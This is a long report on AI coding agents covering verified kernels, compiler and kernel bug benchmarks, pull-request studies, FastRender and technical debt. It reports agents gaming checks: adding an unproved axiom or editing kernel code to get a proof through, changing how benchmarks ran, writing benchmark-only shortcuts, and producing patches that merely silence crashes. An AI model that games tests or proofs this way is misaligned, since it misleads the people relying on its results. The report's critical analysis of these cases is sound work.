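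The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten of them in the kernel. The other was in xv6's text-search program, which silently stopped searching when it reached a line of 1,023 characters or more. In one of the kernel bugs, xv6 never turned on a memory feature that is off by default in the RISC-V specification. Developers had missed this because they had tested xv6 only on an emulator that starts with the feature on.

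Agents sometimes tried to get round a bug. While creating a file, xv6 could briefly leave the file's record unlocked, and the agent couldn't prove that no other process would interfere. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code. On another it added an axiom, a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof. The researchers caught the axiom because an automatic report listed every assumption behind the main theorem. The claim about interference was false, and so couldn't be proved, because another function marked deleted files as free too early.

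The researchers found a worse gap almost by accident when, near the end, they asked an agent to confirm that the whole project was complete. The agent replied that the proof of crash safety was vacuous, because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every power cut. The agents had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. The work then had to be redone with the disk as the crash left it.

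Keeping the proof up to date took little work. The researchers updated it 26 times for new versions of xv6, and in the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took an agent 35 minutes and the longest took 12.2 hours. Designing the proof took more work from the researchers, who typed about 160,000 words of instructions. They found agents poor at inventing abstractions and at deciding which part of the kernel should control shared data.

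Agents can also write new verified software, though the examples are smaller. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend and proved five compiler optimisations correct, without de Moura touching the code. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that generates databases spread over several computers, and their proofs, in hours instead of months.

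### Choosing what to prove

zstd also shows how much depends on the statement. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer describes writing a zstd decoder in Lean and having language models prove facts about one of its tables. The decoder moves between numbered states, and each state stands for a symbol and leads to a range of possible next states. In a small example with 16 states, the symbol B has five, which lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. Together they reach every state exactly once. If they missed state 3, the only state for the symbol D, then D could never follow B.

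The specification gives three sample tables, which the programmer used as ordinary tests. The programmer also stated the general rule, along with three others, for every table the code can build. Several models could prove all four rules in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, although they had to rewrite some of the table-building code to make it easier to reason about.

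Luu's agents also had Lean, but they proved facts that didn't matter. The models may have differed, but the more obvious difference is that someone who understood the decoder told the models what the decoder relied on. Galois's earlier essay, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, described a similar division of work, in which Claude Code completed many difficult steps but needed a human "project manager".

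None of these rules sets a minimum speed for the decoder, and in ImperialViolet's test it ran at a tenth of the speed of the standard zstd program. Verified code can also be fast. Lean (2026) reports that SampCert, verified code that Amazon uses to add random noise to data for privacy, is more than twice as fast as a rival library at one of its main tasks. Engineers still have to measure speed separately.

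### Could anyone specify a browser or a business app?

Agents could prove their own code correct for parts of a browser engine. The HTML standard describes parsing as a series of exact steps, so engineers could translate those steps into Lean and have agents prove that a faster parser always builds the same tree. Image decoders are much like zstd. Page layout would be harder, because its rules interact in many ways and the result depends on fonts and screen sizes.

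The most valuable theorem about a browser would be that one site can never obtain another site's data. Stating it requires listing every way information might leak, including through timing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich haven't yet proved this kind of property even for xv6.

Size is a further obstacle. Assuming a round figure of 10 million lines, a browser engine is about 1,500 times as long as xv6. If effort grew only in proportion to size, the subscriptions would cost $4.5 million, which a large company could afford. But the work would also take about nine million prompts, compared with the 6,058 the researchers sent their agents for xv6. Engineers could sensibly start by proving the components that handle untrusted data and continue to test the rest.

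A business app is much smaller, and some of its rules are easy to state. A payment system's developers could prove that every transfer takes as much from one account as it adds to another. In the hospital booking app from earlier, they could prove that no screen or request gets around the agreed access rules. Such proofs would catch some of the faults that leaked data from vibe-coded apps, but they would not catch a leak caused by a hosting service that makes the app public by default.

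It is hard for an agent to check code against requirements that the customer hasn't decided or written down. For example, an agent can prove that a sales dashboard's regional totals add up to the company's revenue, but the proof holds whether each sale is assigned to the buyer's region or the salesperson's, so it doesn't show which assignment is right. The blogger Michael Timbs argues that the hardest part of software is deciding what code should exist, and that people who expect quick automation confuse checking code with knowing that it is the right code.

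Agents can draft the specification as well. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes agents that turn a request in ordinary language into code, a formal specification and a proof. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents worked out specifications for three existing projects, proved over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. But an agent that misunderstands the request can write the same misunderstanding into the specification and the code, and then prove that they agree.

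The manager can't be expected to read Lean, but she could check examples if the agent looked for cases where two readings of her request give different answers. She could say in seconds whether a Leeds salesperson's sale to a Bristol customer counts towards Leeds or Bristol. This applies the advice in Luu's skill to a person's intentions instead of a decoder.

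## Do agents make more errors in foundational code than in application code?

No study found by early December 2026 had tested the same agent on both foundational and application code and counted its errors in the same way. Nobody can therefore say whether agents make at least as many mistakes in compilers and kernels as in a dashboard, as people who would keep them out of foundational code tend to assume. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks of compiler and kernel bugs, records of which pull requests projects accept, and two large studies of programmers' output. Agents solve fewer compiler bugs than bugs in popular Python projects. But the worry is that agents will add new bugs, and an agent that fails to fix an existing one may leave the compiler no worse than before.

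### Why a simple count would mislead

A difference between agents can look like a difference between kinds of software. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that projects accepted an average of 83% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex across different kinds of task, but only 45% of those from GitHub's Copilot. If a compiler's developers used a weaker agent than a dashboard's developers, agents' changes to the compiler could need repair more often even if compilers were no harder for agents to work on.

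The compiler changes may also have been longer, or the reviewers less careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for AI-assisted pull requests and by 54% for the rest. A project that checks agents' code less carefully will release more of their mistakes, even if agents make no more mistakes than people.

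The hardest problem in this comparison is that people search some software for faults much more thoroughly than other software. Syzbot continuously fuzzes the latest Linux kernel and emails new crashes to kernel developers every day. Huang, Mathai and colleagues note in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) that the fuzzer it uses has reported more than 6,000 crashes. Compilers have their own fuzzing tools, such as Csmith and YARPGen, but hardly anyone fuzzes application code like a sales dashboard.

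Suppose agents leave 10 faults in a compiler and 20 in a dashboard. Fuzzers and users find eight of the compiler's faults, while users find five of the dashboard's. A count of known faults makes the compiler look worse, although it has half as many faults in total.

Checks before release have the opposite effect. If a compiler's test suite catches a mistake while the agent is still working, the agent fixes it and the mistake is never recorded. So counting only the faults found after release could make agents look better or worse at compilers than they are, depending on whether most of the checking happens before or after release.

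### Large changes to foundational software

In the newest relevant benchmark, *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents do badly on big changes to big systems. The benchmark contains 100 changes to 29 projects, all of them foundational software. Of these changes, 48 were to compilers, language runtimes and related tools such as Rust, TypeScript and OpenJDK. Most of the others were to data-processing and distributed systems, with three to databases and three to web frameworks.

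For each task, the agent received a proposal that people had written before the change was made, and the code as it stood at the time. The proposals average about 5,000 words. One might describe a new parser for Python, for example. They explain the design, but the agent has to work out which parts of the project to change. Hidden tests then checked whether the new behaviour worked and whether the old behaviour still did.

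The best agents used Anthropic's Opus 5 and completed 14 of the 100 tasks. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol completed at most five. The six models tested did not include Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents of late 2026 might do considerably better.

Opus 5 got further than the 14% figure suggests. Running in Claude Code, it made changes that passed 53% of the tests for new behaviour and 73% of the tests for old behaviour, all of which had passed before the changes. One mistake that stops a program from building can make all its tests fail, so the share of failed tests doesn't show how much of each project Opus 5 broke.

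Agents most often failed by changing only some of the files they needed to change. When Peng and colleagues told them which files to change and what the new interfaces should look like, Opus 5's score in Claude Code rose from 14% to 34%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in Codex rose from 3% to 25%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from fitting a broad design into programs that averaged 2.4 million lines. Application code such as a bank's payment system can be just as large and tangled, and its documentation may be worse.

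Opus 5 scores 14% on LoLBench, while the best models reach roughly 95% on SWE-bench Verified. This gap mostly shows that large changes are harder than small ones, because the average solution changes 5,499 lines in LoLBench and 38 in SWE-bench Verified. LoLBench has too few tasks outside foundational software, and no business apps, to show whether the kind of software matters as well.

### Compiler bugs and ordinary bugs

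Comparing fixes for single bugs keeps the tasks closer in size. In *LLVM-Bench*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 423 real issues from the LLVM compiler project, three-quarters of them bugs. The best agent resolved 11%. They compare this with the 95% on SWE-bench Verified and conclude that agents are far from able to handle LLVM.

The gap is real but smaller than these figures suggest. The 95% comes from the strongest systems available in 2026, while Tian and colleagues tested cheaper or older models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and stopped each agent after 50 steps. Different agents also solved different issues, and the 12 combinations of agent and model together resolved 36% of them.

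Most of the failures were also harmless. Across all the methods tested, including some simpler ones without an agent, almost two-thirds of the incorrect patches were too malformed to apply to LLVM's code, so they couldn't miscompile anyone's program and would at worst waste a maintainer's time. Many others stopped LLVM from building. Only about one in 200 changed the right lines and then failed the tests.

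*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* comes closest to a fair comparison. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 229 crashes and miscompilations in LLVM's optimiser, all reported after August 2024, to mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that many researchers use to compare models. They then looked up the same models' scores with that agent on SWE-bench Verified. They also built a second agent for LLVM and asked an LLVM maintainer to judge every patch that passed the tests.

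| Model | SWE-bench Verified | LLVM, general agent | LLVM, special agent | LLVM, special agent, judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 65.0% | 21.0% | 51.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 69.6% | 24.4% | 35.8% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.0% | 38.9% | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 9.2% | 14.4% | 5.2% |

With the general agent, every model did much worse on LLVM than on SWE-bench. The size of the fixes doesn't explain the gap, because LLVM's developers had fixed these bugs by editing an average of 18.5 lines, and three-quarters of the bugs needed changes to only one function. The agents also had help on LLVM that they lacked on SWE-bench, including a tool that built the compiler and ran the relevant tests.

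Part of the gap may come from memorization. SWE-bench dates from 2023, so the models could have seen its fixes in training, while the LLVM bugs were newer. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on kernel crashes. Gemini 3 Pro stopped 78% of the crashes that developers had fixed before the model's training data ended, and 73% of those fixed later. If memorization helps about as much on SWE-bench, it explains only a small part of GPT 5's 44-point drop.

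The bug reports also differ in how much they explain. One SWE-bench task concerns Django, a framework for building websites, which read two-digit years by a fixed rule, so 69 always meant 2069 and 70 always meant 1970. The report quotes the relevant standard and explains that the code should take account of the current year. One of the LLVM reports contains only a short program, the compiler's faulty version of it, and an input for which they give different results. The original program turns a tiny negative number positive, but the compiled version leaves it negative. It is very easy to check whether a fix works for that input, but the agent has to work out which optimisation went wrong and why.

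Better tools closed much of the gap for GPT 5. The specialized agent could pause LLVM just before the fault, inspect its data, and look up the rules of its internal language. With these tools GPT 5 solved 52% of the bugs, up from 21%. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse with them because it often got the format of its tool calls wrong. An agent's score on compiler bugs therefore depends heavily on whether it has tools for working on compilers.

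Zheng and colleagues took the SWE-bench scores from published results instead of running the tests themselves, and they say the comparison illustrates the difficulty of compiler bugs but doesn't measure it exactly. The models in the comparison date from late 2025. The comparison also provides little evidence about application code. Tian and colleagues call the SWE-bench projects "application-level" and give Django and pytest, a tool for running tests, as examples, but programmers build other software with both. The results suggest that agents have more trouble with an optimising compiler than with a Python framework, both of which are foundational code.

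### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

The maintainer's verdicts in the last column of the table are more worrying than the low scores. GPT 5 with the special agent produced 118 patches that passed every test, but the maintainer judged only about 46 sound enough to send to LLVM's developers. For every model, fewer than 42% of the passing patches were valid. People who distrust agents worry about this kind of mistake, since a project that relied on tests alone would have merged the invalid patches.

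People's patches often need correcting as well. When LLVM's own developers first submitted fixes for the bugs in this benchmark, reviewers accepted fewer than half without further bug fixes. A fair comparison with agents should allow for these human mistakes. It still doesn't show that agents are as good as people, because the agents produced no passing patch at all for many of the bugs, and one expert's verdict on a finished patch isn't the same as a round of ordinary review.

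Results for the Linux kernel follow a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues tested agents on 534 crashes that Syzbot had found. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tried, stopped 74% of the crashes, but only 20% of its patches did essentially the same thing as the developers' fix. The share of correct patches is somewhere in between, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct.

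Some patches were the kind of band-aid Torvalds complained about. An agent might make the function return early so that it never reached the faulty code, or replace a bad value with an acceptable one when the function should have reported an error. Letting agents test their patches against the crash made this more likely. With testing, Gemini 3 Pro stopped 75% of crashes, up from 58%, but the share of its patches that matched the developers' fix stayed at 15%.

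The kernel results also show why all these scores need to be interpreted cautiously. Opus 4.5 scored 74% on the kernel, while a different model scored 11% on LLVM, although both programs are enormous and widely used. The success criteria differed too. A kernel patch counted as a success if the crash stopped, while an LLVM patch had to pass the compiler's whole test suite.

Wrong patches also pass the tests in ordinary projects. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about one in 20, whose tests were too weak to reject some incorrect solutions. This can't be compared directly with the LLVM result, where most of the passing patches were invalid, because *UTBoost* looked for weak tests by generating extra ones, while the LLVM maintainer read each patch. If an experienced Django developer read every passing Django patch, the number of rejections would surely rise, but nobody knows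 by how much.

Benchmarks also tend not to publish how often agents break working code, which is the figure that matters most here. *TDAD* (2026) points out that the SWE-bench software runs tests for regressions, but the public rankings don't show the results. Two agents that each solve 80% of the tasks get the same score, even if one breaks the programs in the remaining 20% and the other leaves them unchanged.

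### Which pull requests get accepted

Maintainers' decisions to merge or reject agents' pull requests cover a wider range of software than benchmarks do. Most studies of these decisions use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 of these from well-known projects and found that maintainers had merged 61%. *VeeReview* (2026) cites an earlier finding that maintainers rejected 46% of agents' bug fixes.

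These studies compare agents, kinds of task and reasons for rejection. None appears to report results separately for foundational software and application code, although the data would probably allow it. Someone would have to sort the projects by hand, since GitHub doesn't record whether a repository contains a database or a booking app.

Acceptance is a poor measure of errors. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same projects. Common reasons for rejection were that the pull request had been abandoned, that it duplicated someone else's work, or that the build or tests failed. Zig's maintainers would reject even a correct patch from an agent, so counting their rejections as errors would overstate how often agents make mistakes in compiler code.

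A merged pull request may also contain mistakes that nobody looked for. Only 40% of the 33,596 pull requests that *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) takes from AIDev received a review or comment from anyone but the author. The set ends in July 2025, which makes it old for this field. It is also lopsided, since Codex opened 65% of the pull requests and Claude Code just over 1%, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

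Security faults in application code are even harder to compare with compiler faults. The Lovable count from earlier found private data leaking from one app in 40, while Regehr's tests of Carlini's compiler counted miscompiled programs. Neither rate can be converted into the other, because one leaking app might contain a single fault or 30, and a single compiler fault can miscompile thousands of programs.

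### A company that doubled its pull requests

The best data on agents in everyday business software come from one company, which sells customer-support software to other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They had unlimited access to Cursor and Claude Code.

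The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI alone raised output by about 46%.

Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings give some support to the view that agents are safe enough for business software.

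But reverts only record mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. If a dashboard assigns sales to the wrong region and nobody spots it, there is no revert. If somebody spots it a month later, when other changes depend on the code, they will probably write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

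People also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. With less human review, the revert rate could stay the same even if faults increased. In an invented example, 30 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and people notice ten of those in time and revert five, a revert rate of 0.5%. If the number of faulty changes doubled to 60 but people still noticed ten and reverted five, the revert rate would not change, but users would encounter at least twice as many faults.

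A steady fault rate also means more faults in total when output doubles. Reverts per developer rose by about 40%, even though reverted changes made up a smaller share of the work.

The company has no compiler team to compare with, but He and colleagues compared older and newer repositories of its application code. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. That fits Zechner's view that agents are better at new programs than at existing ones, and it suggests that a study comparing compilers with dashboards must account for the age of the code. GCC is nearly 40 years old, much older than most dashboards, so a difference that seemed to come from the kind of software could easily come from its age. The newer repositories also used more modern languages, which may have contributed to their larger gain.

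### More code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier and compares what they did next. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases.

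Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, merge it and decide when to release it. In their model, even unlimited code would lead to only a limited number of releases unless people also did more of that work.

They also checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps generally rose, but people's total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't rise in any of the four. More of the new apps attracted almost no users. These may be bad apps, or people may not have found them yet.

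Releases don't measure errors, so the 30% isn't evidence that most agent-written code is unfit to release. A careless team that publishes a broken version and then two more to repair it can have more releases than a careful team that spends another month testing. Many business apps never have a release, because the company updates its own server several times a day. Demirer and colleagues can judge quality only from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that companies build for their own use, which includes nearly every dashboard.

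### How researchers could settle it

A direct test would compare changes made by agents and by people in both foundational software and application code. A company like Microsoft, which makes compilers as well as business software, could run it on its own projects. It would use new tasks, so that the answers weren't in any model's training data, and match them by the size of the change and the age of the code. It would then assign each task at random to a person or an agent, because developers would otherwise give agents the tasks they expected agents to do well.

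The comparison should use the same agent for both kinds of code, but GPT 5's results on LLVM show that identical tools aren't necessarily fair. An agent building a website needs a browser, not a compiler debugger. Researchers could run each task twice, once with basic tools and once with the tools a professional in that field would use. Reviewers would have to spend the same time per hundred lines on every change, without knowing who or what wrote it.

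The researchers could correct for differences in detection by planting faults. Suppose they add 20 to the compiler and 20 to the dashboard, and people and fuzzers then find 16 of those in the compiler and five in the dashboard, or 80% and 25%. If the same search also finds eight of the agents' own faults in the compiler and five in the dashboard, the likely totals are 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 and 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20, so the dashboard probably has more faults even though the search found fewer there. The correction is accurate only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones.

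Peng and colleagues tested their own benchmark in a similar way. They made 1,688 deliberately wrong versions of the official solutions, for example with a wrong default value or a missing feature. The projects' original tests for the new features caught only 61% of these versions. After the researchers added 754 tests, the combined set caught 96%. So even well-known compilers and databases can have tests that miss many plausible mistakes in new code.

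The useful comparison is between agents and people within each kind of software. Suppose people leave faults in 4% of compiler changes and 6% of dashboard changes, while agents leave them in 8% and 12% respectively. Agents would then be twice as error-prone as people in both, and the only special reason to keep them out of compilers would be the number of programs that depend on a compiler. If agents instead left faults in 12% of compiler changes and 6% of dashboard changes, they would be three times as error-prone as people on the compiler and no worse on the dashboard, which would strongly support keeping them to application code.

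To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fault rates of 5% and 10%, the study would need about 435 changes in each of four groups, or 1,740 in all. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 40 developers submit that many pull requests in a month. Showing that the gap between agents and people is wider in one kind of software than in the other would take several times as many changes. Finding the faults would take far more work than producing the changes, especially in the dashboards, which have no oracle to check their output against.

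## How large, repetitive and hard to maintain is code written by agents?

Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Suppose an online shop calculates sales tax in one function, and an agent adding refunds writes a second function that does the same thing. Both give the right answer, so neither would add to a count of faults. When the tax rate changes, a developer who doesn't know about the second function updates only the first, and the shop starts refunding the wrong amounts.

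The second function is a code clone, meaning it repeats what other code in the same project already does. Clones are a kind of technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier.

### Why agents write more code than they need

An agent has to find an existing function before reusing it. It usually searches the project for likely words and reads the files that match. If an online shop's tax function is called `apply_vat`, a search for "sales tax" may miss it. People overlook existing code too, but a developer who has worked on the shop's code for years will probably remember the function. An agent can draw only on its notes and what it has read in that session.

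Tests give agents no reason to write shorter code, because a 50-line solution and a 500-line one can both pass. Tests may even discourage tidying, since deleting old code can make a test fail and leaving it in place never does.

Writing long code also takes an agent much less effort than it takes a person. Someone who would have to type 500 lines looks for a library or a shorter method. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI, which builds a product entirely with Codex, sometimes found it less work to have the agent rewrite part of a public library than to work around the library's quirks. The team's replacement for one small library fits the product exactly, and its tests cover every line. But the team won't receive any bug fixes later made to the public library.

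A finished program can also be much smaller than the total amount of code agents wrote to produce it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues note in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) that Claude added nearly 500,000 lines to Carlini's compiler project within a few weeks. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust. Tests and documentation account for some of the difference, but the agents probably also wrote and threw away a lot of code.

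### Cursor's three-million-line browser

In January 2026 Michael Truell of Cursor announced that agents had built a browser, FastRender, with more than three million lines of code. Cursor's blog post put the total at over a million, and Willison later put it at about 1.6 million lines of Rust. The totals may differ because the code was still growing and people counted different files.

Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind it, started in November 2025 with a personal project to test new models on something hard. He chose a browser because web standards specify clearly what it should do and anyone can see on the screen how well it works. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that at the peak about 2,000 agents worked at once, some 300 to a machine, and made thousands of commits an hour. Planning agents split the job into tasks for worker agents. Willison (2026) explains in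 *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that another agent judged at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Lin could stop a run but couldn't steer it, and the longest run lasted about a week.

The agents had copies of the web standards, error messages from Rust's compiler, and screenshots to compare with reference images. But Lin let them commit code that didn't compile, because he thought that requiring every commit to be perfect would make the agents delay one another. He says that other agents soon fixed the errors and that their number stayed stable.

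This choice probably explains some of the dispute that followed. Cursor had shown a video of FastRender, but outsiders couldn't run the browser. Two days after Cursor's post, a programmer using the name embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that trying to compile it produced 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly, and embedding-shapes suspected that FastRender had never compiled at all. At 2,000 commits an hour, 100 commits cover only three minutes, so the sample may have been too small to include a working version, though the agents may have been committing more slowly by then.

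Cursor soon added build instructions, and by 19 January Willison had FastRender running on his Mac. Google's home page was legible, but a huge plus sign appeared near the search button. On Willison's blog, one closing quotation mark appeared several times. Lin later showed him pages from Wikipedia and CNN that were usable but slow to appear. JavaScript didn't work because an agent had disabled it while others were still writing the JavaScript engine.

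### How much of FastRender was original

Truell had said that the agents wrote the engine from scratch, including the part that runs JavaScript. A commenter called nindalf found two libraries from Servo, an existing browser engine in Rust, and one for QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, in the project's list of libraries. The commenter concluded that FastRender was just Servo "with extra steps".

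Willison took the browser's drawing mistakes as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine. But they had borrowed some central parts, including Taffy, a library that works out where to put boxes on a page. Lin says he never told the agents which parts they had to write themselves. One agent added QuickJS because it needed a JavaScript engine before the other agents had finished theirs. The project therefore contained two JavaScript engines, the same kind of duplication as in the sales-tax example but on a much larger scale.

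### FastRender's maintainability score

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the project 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm says changes at that level take about four times as long as in a program that scores 4. FastRender's architecture scored 2.1 because its components depend on one another so closely that changing one could easily cause problems in others.

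The firm sells Sigrid, the tool it used, and gains customers if companies worry about AI-written code. Its verdict is still plausible, because it has used the same method on tens of thousands of other systems, and embedding-shapes, who had nothing to sell, also thought the code was poor. The fourfold delay is weaker evidence, because the firm predicted it from the score and didn't time any changes to FastRender.

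Software Improvement Group also says that FastRender has as much Rust as 110 developers would write in a year. This estimate depends only on the amount of code, so if the agents had built the same browser in a third of the code, it would fall to about 37 developer-years, even though the result would be better. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, called FastRender "incredibly bloated". He said that Servo and another new browser, Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each, according to the extracts from The Register in Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*.

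Cursor didn't intend people to use FastRender. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), one of the company's engineers says he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Lin was studying how to coordinate agents and prioritized their speed over tidy code. FastRender is therefore good evidence of what agents produce when nobody limits them, but weaker evidence for agents working under limits.

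### A browser in 20,000 lines

Annoyed by Cursor's publicity, the programmer embedding-shapes built a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust. The programmer, posting on Hacker News as embedding-shape, had set a limit of three days, ruled out third-party Rust libraries, and required support for Windows, macOS and the X11 display system used on Linux. The browser could use what the operating system provides, such as text drawing. The engine and its Linux support take up about 14,000 lines, and the other 6,000 are for Windows and macOS.

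Willison downloaded the one-megabyte program and opened his blog in it. Everything was in the right place except for one missing image. He also found the code pretty readable.

In the discussion of *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, embedding-shape says the agent was Codex running GPT-5.2. Cursor's long run also used GPT-5.2, so the model doesn't explain why FastRender is 80 to 150 times as long. Some of the difference is in scope, because FastRender's agents were also writing a JavaScript engine. But embedding-shape could also look at the browser after each step and tell the agent what to do next, and the three-day limit was a reason to leave things out. Lin's agents had no such limit and nobody to tell them to stop adding code.

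The small browser still falls far short of Servo, which has about 50 times as much code. It shows that an agent can write a short, readable first version with someone directing it, but not that the code would stay short as the browser grew. Willison now expects a small team using AI to build a production-grade browser by 2029.

### Libraries that do well on their tests

Agents have also written databases and other libraries, some of them not especially large. VibeSQL, an SQL database written entirely by agents, has more than 215,000 lines of Rust. That is roughly 40% more than SQLite's 155,000 or so lines of C, although the two projects have different features and may count lines differently. VibeSQL passes all of the roughly 5.9 million tests in SQLLogicTest, which SQLite's developers started. These tests check only the answers to queries, not speed or ease of maintenance.

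Speed tests can also mislead. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes leaving GPT-5.6 Sol to work for a month on a library for regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. He told the agent not to tailor the library to the benchmarks but otherwise hardly supervised it. The finished library appeared 1.4 times as fast as Rust's well-established one on a large public set of benchmarks. On a second set the agent hadn't practised on, it was ten times slower, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up.

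After Luu told the agent that he would also judge it on hidden benchmarks, its library improved until it was 2.4 times slower than Rust's on those benchmarks. He then found that the agent had changed how the first set of benchmarks ran. When measured properly, its library was 1.5 times slower than Rust's on that set. Another shortcut handled a pattern that always matches the whole text exactly once. The benchmark only counted matches, so the library returned one without reading the text. The result was correct, but a shortcut like this is useless outside the benchmark and adds code to maintain.

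Luu wrote this up quickly and warns that some of the numbers may be wrong. He doesn't recommend the library, but he thinks agents have made it much easier to write such a library for one company's searches. A library like that could run those searches faster than a general one. But if 50 companies each have their own version, 50 teams will later have to look for security flaws that the maintainers of one shared library could have fixed for everyone.

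### Repetition in pull requests

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured repetition in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python library for building AI agents. Many clone-finding tools look for matching text, so they could miss functions that do the same thing but have different names and structures. The researchers instead used a model that turns functions into lists of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. They compared each new function with every existing function in the project and gave each pull request the score of its closest match. A score near 1 means that a new function does almost the same thing as an existing one.

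The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests, 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people's. This doesn't mean that agents wrote 87% more duplicate code, because the gap was clearest among scores between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may be related without one being a copy of the other. The averages are also so low that many pull requests may have scored zero because they added no functions. If so, agents' average may be higher partly because they add functions more often.

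The researchers also studied a wider set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. On average, agents added 24 lines of code and people added 23. People removed more, 26 lines compared with 17, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also used software to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on the same set of pull requests. Reviewers were more often neutral or pleased about agents' pull requests than about people's, and less often angry or disgusted. Huang and colleagues think agents' code looks so plausible that reviewers relax and miss the repetition. But reviewers may simply see little point in getting angry at a program. The researchers didn't test whether reviewers reacted mildly to the most repetitive pull requests in particular, which they would need to show to support their explanation.

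### Technical debt and how long it lasts

Liu and colleagues looked for a wider range of problems in 302,579 commits to 6,299 public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin had written or helped write every commit. The researchers ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit to exclude problems that were already there. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and together they introduced 484,366 problems.

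Nine in ten of these were "code smells", which make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily break it. The most common was code that handles every kind of error in the same way. In ArchiveBox, which saves copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a function that loads a data file and continues without a message if anything goes wrong. A user with a damaged file would see that information was missing but not know why. The developers fixed the problem within hours.

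Of the problems that the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the projects' latest versions. Age made little difference, with 21% of problems less than three months old surviving and 23% of those more than nine months old. Developers seem to remove most problems early and leave the rest, though the researchers compared different problems at each age instead of following the same ones over time. A problem also counts as removed if somebody deleted the whole file, so removal doesn't always mean that someone noticed the problem.

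These figures can't show whether agents leave more technical debt than people do. Liu and colleagues had no comparison group of human-written code, because many developers use AI without labelling it. They cite earlier research that found code smells also lasted a long time in human-written projects.

The AI-assisted commits also removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748). But they added more correctness problems than they fixed, and about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed. Two researchers examined a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 86% were real. The checkers can't measure how well a program is divided into parts, which was one of FastRender's weaknesses.

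### Upkeep after the code is merged

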